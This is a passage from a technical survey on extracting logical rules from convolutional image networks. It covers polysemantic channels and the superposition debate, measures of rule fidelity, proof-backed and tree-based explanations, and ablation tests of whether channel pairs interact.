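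The name also depends on the threshold. Suppose a lower threshold makes 3,000 pixels active, of which 2,200 show bed and 350 show pillow. The scores become 0.46 and 0.11, and the name changes to "bed". A rule learner uses a different threshold to decide whether the literal is true. In ERIC, for example, the literal is true if the channel's norm is above average, so it can be true in images where no pixel reaches the threshold used for naming. VisionLogic's blurring test avoids this mismatch because it checks whether a region keeps the predicate itself true.

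### What polysemantic channels do to a rule

A polysemantic channel responds to several seemingly unrelated things. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer et al., 2025) gives the example of channel 1660 in a ResNet-50, which responds strongly to both digital clocks and cauliflowers.

Overlap scores work poorly for channels that respond to more than one concept. If a channel marks exactly 1,000 pixels of clock and 1,000 pixels of cauliflower, with no errors, each label scores only 0.5, because the overlap is 1,000 pixels and the union is 2,000. Only the combined label "clock or cauliflower" scores 1. A method that names channels from the few images with the highest activations may miss cauliflower entirely if clocks produce slightly higher values.

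If a channel responds to both clocks and cauliflowers, its literal in a rule means "clock or cauliflower". Suppose the rule "channel 1660 ∧ tiles → kitchen" matches 100 images: 60 kitchens with a cauliflower, 30 kitchens with a clock and 10 bathrooms with a clock. Its precision is 90% overall, but 100% on the cauliflower images and only 75% on the clock images. If the second literal also had two meanings, the conjunction could be true for four reasons.

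If channel c responds to two different things, ¬c requires both to be absent. A rule that predicts a bedroom only if channel 1660 is inactive sensibly excludes images of vegetables, but it also rejects bedrooms with a digital alarm clock, because the channel responds to both.

An ambiguous channel need not lower a rule's fidelity, since the rule learner works with truth values rather than names. The learner may add a literal only to resolve the ambiguity. In "channel 1660 ∧ leaves → cauliflower", for example, the leaves may serve only to rule out clocks. A reader could easily mistake the rule for evidence that the network recognises a cauliflower by combining two of its parts.

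### Splitting a channel in two

Hesse and colleagues developed a method that replaces a polysemantic channel with separate ones. It first finds channels relevant to at least two classes. A channel is relevant to a class if it accounts for more than 3% of the class score in over 75% of that class's training images. Relevance to two classes doesn't show that a channel is polysemantic, because a channel relevant to two dog breeds may detect something that both breeds have.

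To tell the cases apart, the method calculates, for each class, how much every channel in the layer below contributes on average to the channel in question. It then compares the two lists by cosine similarity. If the similarity is below 0.5, different inputs drive the channel in the two classes, and the method treats it as polysemantic. For clocks and cauliflowers, channel 1660 had a similarity of 0.47, just below the threshold.

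The method then inserts an extra layer with three new channels in place of the old one. Write the old channel's activation as K + F + S, where K comes from inputs that matter mainly for clocks, F from inputs that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and S from all other inputs. The new channels are

first = K + S, second = F + S, third = S,

and first + second − third gives back K + F + S. For a clock image with K = 3, F = 0 and S = 0.5, the new channels have the values 3.5, 0.5 and 0.5, and the rest of the network receives 3.5 as before. The predictions therefore stay the same, provided that the network combines the three values before it replaces negative totals with zero.

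Hesse and colleagues applied this to every channel that met their criteria in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50. The table gives average activations on ImageNet validation images, as a percentage of the original channel's activation:

| Images | First new channel | Second new channel | Third new channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| First class | 114% | −9% | 0% |
| Second class | −21% | 125% | 0% |

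Each of the first two channels responds to one class and hardly at all to the other. If recovery were exact, the first two columns minus the third would equal 100%, but they give 105% and 104%, so the published averages are slightly off. The separation was also incomplete for channel 1660, where an artificial image that strongly activated its clock channel still contained faint cauliflower patterns.

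Hesse and colleagues set the thresholds by hand. They chose 0.5 because nearly all class pairs below it were also far apart in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The method handles only two concepts at a time. Because it relies on class labels, it also can't detect a channel that responds to two unrelated things within the same class. A rule learner could use the new channels as separate literals, though Hesse and colleagues did not try this.

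Low similarity shows that different inputs drive the channel, but clocks and cauliflowers may still have something visible in common. A channel could respond to one general pattern that different channels in the layer below detect in different objects. Researchers began to dispute in 2026 whether most polysemantic channels work this way.

### The superposition account

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs more features than it has channels represents unrelated features in the same channels. This causes little interference if the features rarely occur together.

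Four channels can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair of channels. For example, a clock activates channels 1 and 2, a cauliflower 1 and 3, and a car 2 and 3. Each channel then takes part in three unrelated features, but the conjunction c1 ∧ c2 still identifies a clock if no other feature is present at the same position. If a clock and a cauliflower appear together, channels 1, 2 and 3 are all active, and c2 ∧ c3 wrongly indicates a car. Two or more features coincide at about 0.15% of positions if each occurs independently at 1% of positions, and at 58% if each occurs at 30%.

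If a single feature is spread across several channels, a conjunction in a rule may not be a combination of meaningful parts. The rule c1 ∧ c2 would look like an interaction between two detectors, but it would identify a single feature, and neither literal would have a useful meaning on its own.

Polysemantic channels can also arise without superposition. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three ways this can happen. In one, a network has enough channels for its features but stores them in directions that don't line up with single channels. For example, if two channels store features f and g as f + g and f − g, each channel depends on both features.

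The classic evidence for superposition in image networks came from InceptionV1, where one channel responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) presents another example, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of unrelated dog channels in the next layer.

### Cammarata's reinterpretation of InceptionV1

Cammarata, who helped produce that evidence, rejected it in October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1. He blames the confusion on an architecture that trained its later layers poorly and on weak tools for studying them. He calls the essay a working hypothesis.

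A Chinese news report, 高 (2026), *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, describes how Cammarata came to reinterpret the two examples. Researchers had often interpreted a channel by generating an image that activates it as strongly as possible. ImageNet contains so many cats and dogs that whiskers and fur appeared in these images even when the channel did not depend on them. Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photographs activate the channel, and also looked at what suppresses the channel most.

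On this reading, the cat-and-car channel detects a V shape. Pointed fox faces, flames, the fronts of cars and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats activate it, while balls, wheels and round faces suppress it. The supposed dog channels detect objects that face the camera and look symmetrical. The signal from a car passes through them and continues to the circuits for both cars and dogs. Cammarata adds that the superposition account would require a later channel that recovers a hidden car from the combination of dog channels, and that no such channel exists. He also says he knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

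His other evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1 with a changed architecture but the same model size and training data. Almost none of the channels in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret, but he reports that 99 to 100% were after the change. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had coarser channels, such as a single car channel where a larger network had several for different kinds of car, but these channels did not mix unrelated things.

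In a more extreme test, which 高 also describes, the team cut one layer from 480 channels to 10 and trained the network from scratch. All ten channels were interpretable. One of them detected curves and loops, replacing ten detectors for curves at different angles. This is evidence against the idea that having too few channels forces unrelated features to share one, but the layer is fairly early, and many of its features are variations on curves and circles that merge naturally. A late layer with hundreds of unrelated objects would be a harder test.

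Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization", in which a unit gradually comes to detect neighbouring things during training. In a language model, a unit that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The beginning and end of such a chain look unrelated to anyone who hasn't seen the steps between them.

The 99 to 100% figure applies to the improved network. Cammarata acknowledges that the original architecture still produces messy late layers when he retrains it, though he thinks their channels have spread to related concepts in a reasonable way. Explaining a channel after seeing what activates it is also risky, because a broad enough description will fit almost any collection of images. The label "V shape" would be more convincing if it correctly predicted the channel's response to new images, including V-shaped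 objects unlike any in the original set.

### Replies and evidence from language models

The essay drew praise and criticism, and much of the debate concerned language models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises three sceptical replies. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center put the field's current understanding of leading models at less than 0.01% and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the picture significantly. None of these replies, as reported there, offers a different reading of the cat-and-car channel. Cammarata accepted that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter. Rules written in terms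 of channels are meant to answer that question.

Several studies of the hidden units of language models, which the researchers call neurons, followed in November 2026. Cammarata and his colleagues at Goodfire found that most neurons in one large model have a single or clearly dominant role. But Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

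*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron contributes to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. One neuron was active for both a password-cracking program and the author of the Gospel of John, and in both cases it promoted the word "John". A channel in an image network could likewise be activated by unrelated images but have a single effect. Naming it only after those images would then make it look less coherent than it is.

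Rules could still be long even if each channel had a clear meaning. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models must keep active to leave their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. If image networks behave similarly, a rule listing every channel that matters would get longer as the network grew.

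Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, takes a position between the two sides. She expects features to share space in the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output, but not in the MLP neurons. ResNets also keep a running total, and the 2,048 final feature maps that VisionLogic uses are part of it. If her argument carries over to image networks, we should expect superposition in these maps.

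### Consequences for rules over raw channels

If superposition is common, a rule learner should first separate the features, for example with a sparse autoencoder, and then learn rules over those features instead of the raw channels. But as Hesse and colleagues point out, the autoencoder only approximates the layer's output, so the rules would approximate something that is already an approximation. According to 高, Cammarata's team also found that the features from such autoencoders responded to a range of inputs several times broader than the original channels did.

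If Cammarata is right, raw channels are reasonable literals but many of their names are wrong. Photographs annotated with objects have no outlines for "V shape" or "facing the camera", so overlap scoring would give the V-shape channel a low score for every label and might name it "car". A rule with the literal "car" would then seem absurd when a fox satisfied it, although the channel was behaving consistently.

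Negated literals would still be ambiguous. Round shapes suppress the V-shape channel, but the network replaces negative values with zero, so the channel is inactive for both a wheel and a blank wall. The literal "not V" is therefore true whether there is evidence of a round object or no evidence at all.

His result also can't be assumed to hold for the networks in most of the rule-learning studies. Many of those studies used VGG-16, which dates from 2014, the same year as InceptionV1, and lacks later improvements to training. The channel for clocks and cauliflowers comes from ResNet-50, a somewhat newer design. It isn't known whether the channel's two triggers share a visual pattern, but better visualisations could help to settle this.

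### Rules for features that people define

Feature Guided Analysis (FGA) doesn't need to name the channels at all. It begins with a feature that a person has defined, such as a straight line in a handwritten digit, and learns which activations indicate it. Formica, Zanenga and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis*, describe the procedure:

1. Record a layer's activations for a set of images, and mark each image according to whether it has the feature.
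2. Fit a decision tree that predicts the feature from the activations.
3. Find the leaves of the tree that contain only images with the feature or only images without it.
4. Turn the path to each of these leaves into a rule.

One of their illustrative rules is

(N31 ≤ 4.32) ∧ (N45 ≤ 1.94) → feature present,

where N31 and N45 are neurons in the same layer. The conclusion has a meaning that people understand, while the conditions remain numbers. Superposition is less of an obstacle here, because a conjunction can pick out a feature that is spread over several units. But the rule shows only that someone can read the feature from the layer, and the network may not use it.

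By construction, these rules make no errors on the training images. Their weakness is coverage, which Formica and colleagues call recall, because FGA uses only the rule that applies to the most images. To increase coverage, the researchers join several rules with "or". The paths of a tree exclude one another, so the rules' coverages add up. In the paper's example, one rule correctly identifies 2,900 of 4,000 images with the feature and another identifies the remaining 1,100, so coverage rises from 72.5% to 100%. The first rule also matches 31 images without the feature and the second matches 221, so precision falls from 98.9% for the first rule alone to 94.1% for the two together.

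The main tests used a small network for handwritten digits and two networks that classify tissue samples from three types of lymphoma. These are the averages on test images for the single best rule and for an ensemble of the ten rules with the highest coverage:

| Network | Precision, one rule | Precision, ensemble | Coverage, one rule | Coverage, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 99.7% | 98.8% | 59.6% | 85.3% |
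| Lymphoma, first network | 99.6% | 98.9% | 53.9% | 84.7% |
| Lymphoma, second network | 99.6% | 98.2% | 88.8% | 98.7% |

Ensembles raise coverage a great deal with a small loss of precision, but they are long. On the digits, a single rule had about 20 conditions on average, and ensembles built to reach 95% coverage of the training images had about 780. The second lymphoma network needed only 11 conditions for the same target. An ensemble restores branches of the decision tree that FGA had left out, so its length depends largely on how complicated the tree is.

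The features in these tests were classes or groups of classes. "Line", for example, meant any 1, 4 or 7. The best single rule for it covered only 28.1% of the relevant test images, less than a third, so it may describe one of the three digits instead of a line. The ensemble raised this to 85.4%, perhaps by adding rules for the other digits. In a different digit network, a single rule for "line" covered 92.3%, far more than one digit could account for. All three digits apparently share some pattern of activity in that network, though the pattern need not represent a line.

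The test conditions also made high precision easier to achieve. For lymphoma, Formica and colleagues kept only image patches that an existing network had classified with a score above 95%, which removed the doubtful cases. They read the rules from fully connected layers, where the network has already largely separated the classes. The earlier FGA results they quote were weaker, with average precision of 76.6% and coverage of 61.9% on TaxiNet, a network for guiding aircraft on the ground, and 74.3% and 32.1% on the object detector YOLOv4-Tiny.

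## Fidelity: how well the rules reproduce the network's answers

FGA's rules detect features that people define. Most other rule sets in this field try to reproduce the network's answers, and researchers usually judge them by fidelity. Write f(x) for the network's answer to image x and g(x) for the rules' answer. On n images,

fidelity = (number of images where g(x) = f(x)) / n.

*Evaluating Explainability in Machine Learning Predictions through Explainer-Agnostic Metrics* (2023) uses this formula to score a small decision tree that imitates a classifier. Accuracy instead compares each answer with the true label, and neither score determines the other.

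Take 1,000 photographs of bedrooms and kitchens, and suppose that the network and the rules are each 90% accurate. Their fidelity depends on how far their errors overlap:

| | Errors on different images | Independent errors | Errors on the same images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 800 | 810 | 900 |
| Only the network right | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Only the rules right | 100 | 90 | 0 |
| Both wrong | 0 | 10 | 100 |
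| Fidelity | 80% | 82% | 100% |

If there are two classes, and the network and the rules have accuracies a and b, both above one half, fidelity can lie anywhere between a + b − 1 and 1 − |a − b|.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Suppose a network is 95% accurate and a simple model trained on the true labels is 90% accurate. Rules that agree with the network on 94% of images can be only 89% accurate, if all the disagreements are on images that the network gets right. The rules then match the network closely but are less accurate than the simple model. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports this pattern in networks that predict numbers. In several cases, surrogates with high fidelity predicted worse than linear models trained directly on the data.

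### Rare classes and trivial baselines

If the network answers "kitchen" for 5% of images, a kitchen rule that never fires agrees with it 95% of the time. The table compares this rule with two others:

| Kitchen rule | Fidelity | Agreement on the network's kitchens | Agreement on other images | Kappa | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fires | 95.0% | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Fires on half of the kitchens and nothing else | 97.5% | 50% | 100% | 0.66 | 0.50 |
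| Fires on 90% of the kitchens and 2% of other images | 97.6% | 90% | 98% | 0.78 | 0.52 |

The last two rules have almost the same fidelity, but one misses half of the kitchens and the other misses a tenth. Separate scores for each class show this difference.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the network and the rules would agree if each gave its answers at the same rates as now but independently of the other. For the rule that never fires, chance agreement and actual agreement are both 95%, so kappa is 0. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) accepts a rule as a faithful surrogate only if its average kappa on held-out data is at least 0.8, among other criteria, and none of the three kitchen rules would qualify.

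Skill compares the rules with a stated baseline. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, defines it as

skill = 1 − (disagreement of the surrogate / disagreement of the baseline).

A skill of 1 means perfect agreement with the network, and 0 means no improvement on the baseline. Burger measures disagreement as the average squared difference between probabilities. The table uses the share of images on which the rule and the network give different answers, and its baseline is the rule that never fires.

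A surrogate can also score well overall but fail in one region. Burger trained a small network on artificial two-dimensional data, chose 50 points where the network gave two classes nearly equal scores, and fitted a simple surrogate around each. The surrogates' average skill was 0.742 over the whole neighbourhood of a point but only 0.258 close to it. The low skill near the point barely affects the overall score because only about 4% of the test points lie that close. A rule set for images could do well on clear cases and poorly on photographs near the border between two classes.

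### Unseen images, unanswered images and size

Fidelity should be measured on images not used to learn the rules or set the thresholds, because rules such as NeuroLogic's unpruned formula can memorise the training images. The precision of the score also depends on the number of test images. With 200 images, a measured fidelity of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

Many rule sets give no answer for some images, and researchers differ in how they count these images when calculating fidelity. Suppose that rules give answers for 80 of 100 images and agree with the network on 76. Fidelity is 76% if missing answers count as disagreement, 95% if they are left out, and 96% if they count as agreement. VisionLogic's earlier version left them out, while Boutay and colleagues counted them as agreement. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coverage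 and how missing answers were counted.

Fidelity scores should be reported with the size of the rule set, because a long enough list of rules can imitate almost anything. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, describe the resulting trade-off between fidelity and readability, and note that a single point on it is not enough to judge a method. A curve of fidelity against the number of conditions would be more informative. Exact optimisation could make such curves more meaningful, because poor fidelity would then point to a limit of short rules over the features used rather than a weak search. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), solvers that find optimal trees or rule lists for labelled data can also find optimal surrogates if the network's answers replace the true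 labels.

### The same answers for different reasons

Bonasera and Carrizosa distinguish external fidelity, which is how closely the rules' answers match the network's, from internal fidelity, which is how closely the reasons for those answers match. The formula at the start of this section measures only external fidelity. Internal fidelity is similar to faithfulness and much harder to measure.

The usual test ranks the input features by their importance to the network and to the rules, then compares the two rankings. Kendall's tau compares them by subtracting the number of feature pairs in opposite orders from the number in the same order, then dividing by the total number of pairs. If four channels rank 1, 2, 3, 4 for the network and 2, 1, 3, 4 for the rules, five of the six pairs match and tau is (5 − 1)/6 ≈ 0.67. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists two alternatives. One measures the overlap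 between the features most important to the network and those most important to the rules, and the other compares which changes to an input would change each model's answer.

Two models can agree at one of these levels but not at another. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) studied whether researchers can explain closed language models by studying open ones in their place. Even when two models made similar predictions or had similar internal mechanisms, different parts of the input could drive their predictions.

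Several rule sets can have the same external fidelity because many channels carry overlapping information. If a rule has three conditions, and each could use any of four channels with the same results on the test images, there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally good rules. At most a few of them refer to the channels that the network uses. Choosing the shortest rule doesn't identify those few, since all 64 have the same length. The two CoReX rule sets are a more extreme case, with identical fidelity even though one has 2 channels and the other has 286.

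Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, proved that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead people about which features a model uses. They also gave a condition under which a misleading explanation exists. Applied to channels, it involves three quantities:

- e, the share of images on which the best available rule set disagrees with the network
- r, the share on which the network disagrees with the best model that avoids a certain group of channels
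- s, the fidelity lost when the rules that explain this second model must avoid those channels too.

At least one rule set that omits the group then gives a different answer from the network on at most a fraction e + 2r + s of the images. If e = 1%, r = 2% and s = 1%, its fidelity is at least 94%, even if the network relies heavily on the omitted channels.

Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how a misleading explanation affects people's trust in a model, using a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Their explanation left out both features and used others, such as earlier time in jail and missed court appearances. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model when shown this explanation than when shown its real rules. The explanation was deliberately misleading, but a rule learner that chooses freely among correlated channels could produce a similar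 one by accident.

### Images unlike the test set

Fidelity is an average over a particular set of images, so it depends on the proportion of each kind of image in the set. Suppose the rules agree with a network on 98% of daylight photographs and 60% of night photographs. If 5% of the test set is night photographs, overall fidelity is 96%. It falls to 79% if night photographs make up half of the images in later use.

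Rules can also disagree with the network on new images because channels that were interchangeable in the test set may not be interchangeable there. If the network relies on a bed channel and the rule uses a pillow channel, they agree as long as beds and pillows appear together, but they disagree on a bare mattress or a shelf of pillows in a shop. Odense and Garcez's rules, for example, disagreed with the network on more than a third of the digits altered to mislead it.

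One remedy is to test the rules on deliberately varied inputs, but these must be realistic. Burger generated variations of census records by adding random noise, and about 73% of them broke basic constraints, for example by having negative capital gains. Preserving the correlations between features did not help. Setting channels to random values would probably create similar problems, because many of the combinations could not come from any photograph.

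### Testing the explanation that people see

Before anyone can read a rule, someone must translate its conditions into pictures or words. Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with VisionLogic's, showed in *LOGICXGNN* how much fidelity a rule can lose in this translation. They studied graph neural networks, which classify structures made of nodes and links, such as molecules.

Two earlier methods, GraphTrail and GLGExplainer, learn logical formulas over concepts inside the network and then show each concept to the user as a small piece of a graph. Both measured fidelity using the internal concepts. Geng and colleagues instead applied the rules as a user would read them, with a condition counting as true only if the piece shown occurs in the new graph. An answer counted as correct only if the rule for exactly one class applied and that class matched the network's answer. They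 call the result data-grounded fidelity. These are the averages over three runs:

| Dataset | GraphTrail, concepts | GraphTrail, as shown | GLGExplainer, concepts | GLGExplainer, as shown | LogicXGNN, as shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial graphs | 84.7% | 79.8% | 57.5% | 31.1% | 82.7% |
| Entry into the brain (BBBP) | 97.2% | 50.0% | 52.5% | no rules | 85.3% |
| Mutagenicity | 73.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 39.0% | 81.4% |
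| Anticancer activity (NCI1) | 68.7% | 60.0% | 58.1% | 9.6% | 73.8% |
| Film casts (IMDB) | 66.7% | 35.4% | 53.5% | 0.0% | 74.2% |

The drop from 97.2% to 50.0% occurred because all the molecular fragments that GraphTrail displayed for this dataset were chemically impossible, so its rule as shown matched no molecule. GraphTrail learns rules for one class only and assigns everything else to the other class, so every molecule ended up in that other class. This made one class entirely right and the other entirely wrong, which gives exactly 50% if both classes count equally.

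Geng and colleagues traced the impossible fragments to a programming error that attaches atom types to the wrong nodes. So part of GraphTrail's drop comes from incorrect drawings of its rules, which may still match the network internally. The comparison also favours LogicXGNN because a fragment can meet its conditions by fitting a general description or by matching exactly, while the competitors' conditions require the particular fragment shown. But users see only the fragments, so the lower scores are the relevant ones for them.

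The same check should also apply to rules over channel numbers, although Geng and colleagues tested only graph networks. Researchers calculate the fidelity of "channel 54 ∧ ¬channel 7 → bedroom" from activations, but a reader sees "bed and no sink, therefore bedroom", which may have a much lower fidelity. Researchers could measure that fidelity by applying the rule to photographs using only their object labels, then comparing the results with the network's answers. Padalkar and colleagues came close to this when they manually checked NeSyFOLD's names, but they did not recalculate the rules' answers.

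### From samples to proof

Rules that match a network on all of 1,000 randomly chosen images could still disagree with it on up to about 0.3% of images, at the 95% confidence level. This limit applies only to further images of the same kind. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* contrasts this empirical fidelity with functional equivalence, where the explanation and the original model give the same output for every possible input. Equivalence is easy to check for some kinds of model, such as two decision trees.

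*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* proves that deciding whether a rule holds for every input to a neural network is co-NP-complete, both for networks with ReLU and for a simple kind of network with binary values. Anyone can quickly confirm a counterexample, but no known method can quickly prove, in every case, that none exists.

The proof for ReLU networks builds on the standard hard problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. It turns the formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only for a satisfying assignment. The rule "the output is always below 1" then holds exactly when the formula has no solution, so a fast method for checking rules would also solve the original problem quickly. This is a worst-case result, without experiments on real networks, and a particular network may be much easier to check.

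It is at least as hard to decide whether any network could satisfy a whole set of rules at once, or whether the rules determine the output for every input. The paper also proves that a finite, consistent set of ordinary if-then rules can determine a ReLU network's exact output everywhere only if that output is constant. In any region where the output varies, one can alter the network slightly without breaking a rule. Rules can still determine which class the network predicts, since this requires much less than determining the exact scores.

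For rules over the final channels of a ResNet, checking is simple because only a weighted sum separates the channels from the class scores. Suppose that

bedroom score − kitchen score = 2a₁ + a₂ − 1.5a₃,

where each activation a lies between 0 and 4 and a channel counts as active from 1 upwards. The rule c1 ∧ c2 → bedroom guarantees at least 3 points from the first two channels, but channel 3 can subtract up to 6, so the rule can fail. Adding ¬c3 limits the subtraction to 1.5 and makes the rule certain. With 2,048 channels, a guaranteed rule may need conditions on hundreds of channels that favour other classes. A short rule can have excellent fidelity on photographs without any such guarantee, because the combinations that break it may never occur in a photograph.

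### Formulas with a proof attached

Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues (2025), in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*, generate formulas that come with a proof. Every input that satisfies the formula is certain to receive the stated class from the network. The method

1. writes the network's calculations, the permitted inputs and the statement "the class is not c" as logical constraints,
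2. adds the exact values of one example that the network assigns to c, which makes the constraints contradictory,
3. has a solver prove the contradiction,
4. extracts from the proof a more general condition that still contradicts "the class is not c".

The last step uses Craig interpolation, a technique from mathematical logic. The resulting condition can relate several inputs, for example by limiting a weighted sum of age and cholesterol.

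Inputs that satisfy the formula are guaranteed to belong to the class, but the formula may miss most of the class. In the extreme case, it covers only the original example, as happened with one of the five interpolation algorithms on all three datasets.

The networks were small. One predicted heart attacks from 13 measurements with 50 hidden neurons, another predicted obesity from 15 measurements with hidden layers of 10, 20 and 10 neurons, and the largest classified handwritten digits with 200 hidden neurons. Generating a formula for a digit took about ten seconds, but the average formula had between 209 and about 67,000 conditions, depending on the algorithm. The best simplification reduced 51 conditions to about four for heart attacks, but simplifying the digit formulas mostly ran into the two-hour time limit. Labbaf and colleagues leave convolutional networks for future work.

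### Turning the network into a tree

*Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) describes RENTT, an algorithm that rewrites the network itself as a tree instead of learning a tree that imitates it. Like Zhang and colleagues' decision modes, RENTT relies on a ReLU network being linear as long as the same neurons stay active. The tree checks one neuron after another for activity, and each leaf contains the linear function for the resulting combination of active neurons.

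A complete tree needs a branch for every combination of active and inactive hidden neurons, so a network with 50 hidden neurons could need about 10¹⁵ leaves. RENTT builds only the branches that occur in a given dataset. On that data, the tree's outputs match the network's up to rounding error. A new input can produce a combination that has no branch, and the tree then gives no answer until someone adds the branch from the original network.

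Most of the networks used to test the explanations had 12 hidden neurons, and the largest had 96. Extrapolating from measurements on small networks, Monke and colleagues estimate that 10,000 neurons would require 31 to 630 gigabytes of memory. The last convolutional layer of VGG-16 alone has about 100,000 neurons. Their theory covers convolution and pooling, but their software handles only fully connected networks.

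The exact tree is also unreadable because each test is a weighted sum of all the inputs. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a single test has 150,528 weights. Monke and colleagues accept that the trees are too complex to understand, and instead use them to calculate the importance of each input.

Their exact copies also reveal a weakness in the usual tests of internal fidelity. A network and its tree compute the same answers with the same linear functions, so a method for measuring importance should give the same result for both. On most of the classification tasks, three common methods, LIME, SHAP and BreakDown, gave clearly different results, with average differences often above 200% of the typical importance value. Monke and colleagues suggest that very small importance values may inflate these percentages. Even so, a disagreement between two channel rankings may come from the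 importance method rather than from a difference between the rules and the network. An ablation measures a channel's effect on the network directly, without such a ranking.

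## Faithfulness: testing whether the network uses the combination

An ablation can test a rule such as "A and B, therefore bedroom" on the network itself, but removing one channel at a time isn't enough. To find out whether A and B have a joint effect, a researcher needs four scores for the same photograph. These are the scores in three hypothetical networks:

| Bedroom score | Joint effect | Additive | Redundant |
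|---|---|---|---|
| Both channels present | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A removed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| B removed | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Both removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 2 | 0 | −4 |

The last row uses the formula from the first section, so the first column gives 5 − 2 − 2 + 1 = 2. In the additive network, A adds 2 points whether or not B is present, so the result is 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0.

If each network outputs "bedroom" when the score exceeds 4, the rule A ∧ B fits the first two networks equally well. A correct "and" rule therefore doesn't prove a non-additive interaction, as in the first section's example.

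The redundant channels show why single ablations can mislead. Removing either A or B alone changes nothing, so each channel looks irrelevant, but removing both causes a 4-point drop. Such overlap may be common. *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability* (2026) found that in the early layers of a ResNet-18, channels of the same type shared 1.14 to 1.25 times as much information as channels of different types, but had no more synergy, which is information available only from both channels together. These figures don't measure how removing the channels affects the output.

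*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) introduced the mathematics behind the four conditions and applied it to words and image regions. Two variables interact if the function cannot be written as a sum of two parts, one that ignores the first variable and one that ignores the second. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂), a typical calculation inside a network, cannot be split this way, so x₁ and x₂ interact. If the four conditions are the corners of a rectangle and the scores are heights above them, the interaction is zero exactly when a plane passes through all four points.

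Tsang and colleagues also distinguish the interaction from the pair's total effect, which is the score with both present minus the score with neither. The total effect is 4 in all three columns of the table, so a pair with a negative interaction can still raise the class score. In one of their examples, the words "bad" and "awful" together make a sentiment score more negative, yet their interaction is positive. This happens when the second word adds little to the effect of the first.

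The number of conditions doubles with each literal added to a rule, so three channels require eight conditions and ten require 1,024. Testing a negated literal, such as ¬C in a rule for bedrooms, requires switching channel C on in a photograph where it was off, and there is no obvious choice of how strongly to activate it or at which positions.

### The other channels matter too

The four scores also depend on what the rest of the network is doing. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) gives an example from GPT-2 small, a language model, in a task that requires completing a sentence with the right name. Three components normally supply the name, but backup components take over when they are removed. As a result, removing the three one at a time lowers the model's margin for the right answer by only 0.30 in total, and removing them together lowers it by 0.28, from an original margin of 2.57. The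 three components look additive and almost unimportant, even though the main and backup components together are strongly non-additive. A convolutional network with overlapping channels could hide an effect in the same way.

A complete test would repeat the four conditions for every combination of the other channels. With 512 channels, a single pair would require 2^510 combinations. Tsang and colleagues use only two, one with the other channels as they are in the original input and one with them at a neutral baseline. They square the interaction in each case and average the results. Squaring prevents a positive and a negative result from cancelling out, but it also hides whether both features are required or either one is enough. Their method, Archipelago, is still used for comparison, for example in *H-Sets* (2026), which looks for interacting sets of features in image classifiers.

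Rule learning can reduce the number of channel pairs to test. A layer with 512 channels has 130,816 pairs, and testing them all on thousands of photographs would take a lot of computation. A rule set contains perhaps a few dozen pairs, each of which needs four runs per photograph. The tests should use many photographs that were not used to learn the rules. The results should include the spread as well as the average, since a pair may interact in one bedroom photograph but not in another.

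### Networks that average their last feature maps

For one common design, no experiment is necessary. ResNets average each of the last feature maps over all positions, multiply each average by a weight and add up the results. For a given class,

score = b + w₁ × mean(map 1) + w₂ × mean(map 2) + …,

where b is a constant. Write u for the term that belongs to channel A, v for the term that belongs to channel B, and r for everything else. The four conditions give

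(r + u + v) − (r + v) − (r + u) + r = 0.

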